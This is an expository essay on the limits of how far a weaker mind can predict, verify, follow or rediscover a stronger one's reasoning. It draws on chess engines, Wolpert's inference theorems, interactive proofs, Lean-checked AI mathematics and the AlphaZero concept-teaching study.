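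Yudkowsky asks in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. But he expects Kasparov to win a game between them. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can't predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport but can be confident of getting there.

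We can know the result without knowing the steps, and LessWrong explains how with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. For each position, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If at each move you give a total probability of 10% to moves that are in fact losing blunders, RandomBlue gets through 40 moves without a blunder only 1.5% of the time, while Deep Blue avoids the blunders you can't recognise.

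A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than you realised, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably as bad as it looks.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objects that a thermostat is just as mysterious. If you set it to 20 °C, you can predict the temperature of the room next week but not when the heating will come on. You can't predict the thermostat because you don't know next week's weather, and if you could see the room's temperature, you would know what it would do. But Kasparov's opponent can see the whole board and still can't predict his moves. Failing to predict another mind is therefore evidence of a difference in ability only if both have the same information.

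A system that is unpredictable in one domain can still be predictable in others. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

### Two forecasters who can't both be right

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved that some failures of prediction have nothing to do with intelligence. He treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as a device that someone can set up with a question to get a yes-or-no answer. A device *infers* a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer. Two devices can't both infer each other's answers if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other.

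For example, Rosa and Sam each write "yes" or "no" on a card. Rosa is answering whether Sam will write "yes", and Sam is answering whether Rosa will write "no". If both write "yes", Rosa is right and Sam is wrong. If both write "no", Rosa is right again, and Sam is wrong because he predicted that she wouldn't write "no". If they write different words, Sam is right and Rosa is wrong. Exactly one of them is right, however clever they are.

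The theorem assumes that both devices are part of the universe they make predictions about, and that their questions can vary independently. Without the second assumption, Rosa and Sam might only ever get questions that don't conflict. The theorem makes no assumptions about the laws of physics or the devices' computing power, so it would apply even to a machine with an oracle.

The theorem concerns guaranteed answers, but in this example we can work out the limit for imperfect ones too. If coin tosses decide whether Rosa and Sam each have to answer about "yes" or about "no", their questions conflict half the time, and then only one of them can be right. Their success rates therefore add up to at most 150%. Each could be right 75% of the time, or Rosa could always be right while Sam is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

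Two minds can't fully predict each other, whether they belong to identical twins or to a novice and a master, so this limit doesn't show that either is more intelligent. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, also discusses a more demanding relation, in which one device *strongly infers* another if it can put any question to the other and correctly report the answer, much as a computer can run another computer's programs. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their questions can't vary independently.

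### Testing a prover far stronger than the tester

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as Cole's factors show, and it can work even when the checker can't perceive what the answer is about. Lena tells Omar, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, though they look the same to him. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times. If the balls were identical, Lena could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right every time, Omar can be confident that the balls differ, although he still can't see the difference.

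Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. A *prover*, which may have unlimited computing power, tries to convince a *verifier* that has little time but can toss coins and ask questions. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that the problems a verifier can check in this way (IP) are exactly the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (PSPACE). This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE.

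The main trick is to repeatedly turn a claim about a huge sum into a claim about a slightly smaller one. For example, suppose we add up the values of 3 + *x* + 2*xy* for the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The total is 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16, but a dishonest prover says it is 17.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of *y*, with *x* left as a letter. The honest answer is 6 + 4*x*, which gives 6 and 10 for the two values of *x*, or 16 in total. To defend 17, the prover has to send a different formula, such as 6 + 5*x*.
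2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 56 and the honest one 46, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about a sum with only one letter left.
3. The verifier asks for the original formula with *x* = 10 and *y* left as a letter. The honest answer is 13 + 20*y*, which adds up to 46 over the two values of *y*. The prover needs a total of 56 and sends 18 + 20*y*.
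4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 7, and works out the original formula for *x* = 10 and *y* = 7. The result is 153, but the prover's formula gives 158, so the verifier has caught the lie.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a lying prover goes undetected only if the verifier picks the crossing point. With a million numbers to choose from, that chance is at most one in a million per round. A similar formula with 100 letters has about 10^30 values to add up, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds, and a lying prover gets through all of them undetected at most about once in 10,000 attempts.

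The prover's intelligence doesn't help it cheat, because the guarantee holds against a prover of any power. In the board game Hex, for example, an unbeatable player could prove to a beginner that one side can force a win from a given position, on a board of any size. Beating the beginner wouldn't prove this, since the beginner may have played badly.

Interactive proofs need a precisely stated problem, so they can't be used directly to judge whether a new law would be wise. They also don't have to explain the result, so the beginner may learn that a winning strategy exists without learning what it is.

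### Checking proofs without understanding them

Mathematicians now face a gap like this. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, about 45% of which came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean checks every step, so people can know that a proof is valid without being able to follow it.

People still have to know what the code proves. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the example's symbol for whole numbers includes zero, so the statement is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³) and Lean would reject any proof of it. But if a slip made a statement easier to prove instead of false, Lean would accept a proof, and a careless reader would think it showed more than it did.

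For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

Statements can also be too long to check easily. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions behind the statement take about 5,600 lines of code. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the list. According to the post, the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement is by far the best evidence that it is right. That makes sense, because a mistake in the list would probably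 have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

One person's computer may not even be able to run the checker. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the same author tried to compile it but soon ran out of memory. The code compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So whether "a mathematician" can check an AI's proof depends on which machines and software we count as part of the mathematician.

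Following the proofs is a separate problem. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a writer who found most or all of OpenAI's papers "hard to read, even by experts", but who expects people to produce readable and enlightening versions eventually. A colleague had already got a clearer version of one paper, on the unique games conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, by asking Claude for it. Some of the difficulty therefore came from the writing. If A can't follow B's reasons, B may just have explained them badly. It is cognitive closure only if no explanation could ever help A.

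Long before AI produced any mathematical results, mathematicians relied on results they had not checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. People have also checked and even simplified a human proof without fully understanding it. In 2020, Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for help with a theorem of his own because he still had small doubts about the proof, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections.

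Knowing that something is true can be useful even to someone who doesn't understand why. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers. A valid proof would remove that assumption from all those theorems, even for mathematicians who couldn't follow it.

But people can't necessarily learn from a collection of valid proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report that mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's release ranged from excitement to frustration. Avigad and colleagues think a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean could greatly help discovery, but a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

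### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess lets us measure how well people can follow a stronger player's reasons. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that humans lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

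They first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. Each pattern was a candidate concept. To find out which ones could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and tested it on new ones, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only patterns that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

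Each grandmaster got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. After trying to solve them, the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. They then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
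| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| all | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's new position weakens Black's king enough for White to give up a queen later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then solved two of the next four.

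*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failure. One concept involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards.

The study is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it is small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Nobody took both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between, so the second set may just have been easier. Schut and colleagues also mention that the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general.

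The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that could be taught, at least to another program. The pupils included current and former world champions, and weaker players might have learned nothing from calculations alone. In chess, teacher and pupil also share a board and a notation, while Schut and colleagues think other fields may need new language. Even after the lesson, four of the best players in the world missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

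Teaching can therefore change the answers to the four questions. Before the lesson, the grandmasters could follow ideas they had not found themselves, and afterwards they could sometimes find such ideas on their own.

### Noise and missing decoders

Hutter suggests that a society of increasing intelligence may look more and more like noise from the outside, and that a very advanced one might be impossible to follow. Its members would want to compress their information to save memory, and fully compressed data looks exactly like random noise.

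The claim about compression is correct. If 75% of the digits in a long file are zeros and the rest are ones, a program can shorten the file by about 19% by giving common sequences short codes. Any other pattern would allow a similar saving, so a fully compressed file has no patterns left to notice.

Something can look like noise to us because we lack the decoder, even if its maker is no more intelligent than we are. A compressed holiday photo looks like noise in a text editor. Two equally intelligent societies with different codes would look like noise to each other, so looking like noise can't show which is more advanced. A child can make a shopping list unreadable even to AIXI by encrypting it with a random key as long as the list and using the key only once. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert gives a similar example, in which a scientist watches an encrypted video of a falling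 tree but can't decrypt it, and so doesn't observe the fall.

Giving the outsiders the decoder tests whether the gap is one of intelligence. If they can then follow what the society's members say, there was no gap in intelligence. If the decoded sentences are clear but describe things the outsiders still can't grasp after patient explanation, there is a gap, but compression didn't cause it. Intelligence matters when the outsiders have to find the decoder themselves, as codebreakers do, though no amount of it is enough to break a code like the child's.

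A real society would probably also keep some patterns in its messages, because one wrong digit in a fully compressed file can ruin everything after it. Engineers add repetition to messages that have to survive errors. The society's machines would be even harder to disguise. According to LessWrong, we could tell from an alien machine's pipes and superconducting cables that it was well designed, even without knowing its purpose. Hutter himself expects outsiders to be able to measure some broad statistical and thermal properties.

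He makes a separate argument about speed. As the society accelerates, outsiders could at first record its activity and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment could no longer keep up. They could overcome the lag with patience and the recording limit with better equipment, so neither shows that they couldn't understand what they saw.

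### Which relations can support a ranking

The table applies the four questions to three pairs, naming the weaker mind first. The answers are clearest for the dog. As Wolpert argues, human science includes things that no member of any other species can understand.

| Question | Dog and human | Novice and chess master | Mathematician and AI prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can A predict B's choices? | routines such as walks and meals | usually the winner, but not the moves | rarely the method of a new proof |
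| Can A check B's answers? | only simple ones, such as where the food is | a checkmate in two moves, but not a long-term sacrifice | yes, with Lean, if A understands the statement |
| Can A follow B's reasons once somebody explains them? | no | often for short attacks, less often for long plans | often, given a good explanation and enough time |
| Could A have found B's answers alone? | hardly ever | some short attacks | some, but not those that experts had missed for decades |

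Mathematicians can therefore check an AI's proofs far better than they can predict them, and no single word such as "incomprehensible" describes all three pairs.

A relation can rank minds only if it is transitive, and being able to check another mind's work isn't. Suppose Amir can check proofs of up to 10 pages and Bea can check proofs of up to 100. Bea writes 10-page proofs and Carl writes 100-page ones. Amir can check Bea's work and Bea can check Carl's, but Amir can't check Carl's. The same example, with "follow" in place of "check", shows that being able to follow another mind's work isn't transitive either.

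Lack of understanding between minds isn't transitive. A geometer may be unable to follow a chemist, who can't follow a second geometer, even though the two geometers understand each other.

Ordinary prediction isn't transitive either. Nina can predict what her brother will order in a restaurant, and he can predict what his boss will order, but Nina has never met the boss and may not be able to predict the boss's order. If she could also predict her brother's answer to every question, she could predict the boss's order by working out what her brother would say it will be. Wolpert's strong inference works like this, and it is transitive. It also can't go in a circle. If A strongly inferred B, B strongly inferred C and C strongly inferred A, then A and C would strongly infer each other, which no two devices can do.

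Any of the four questions gives a transitive relation if we compare everything that two minds can do. If Bea can check every proof that Amir can, and Carl can check every proof that Bea can, then Carl can check every proof that Amir can. The same holds for what minds can predict, follow or find. Like other forms of dominance, these comparisons leave many pairs of minds unranked. They can still describe a gap that no series of improvements closes, as Alexander's ordinals do.

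However, the ranking can change with the question. AlphaZero finds better chess moves than any grandmaster, but it can't understand a sentence of a grandmaster's explanation.
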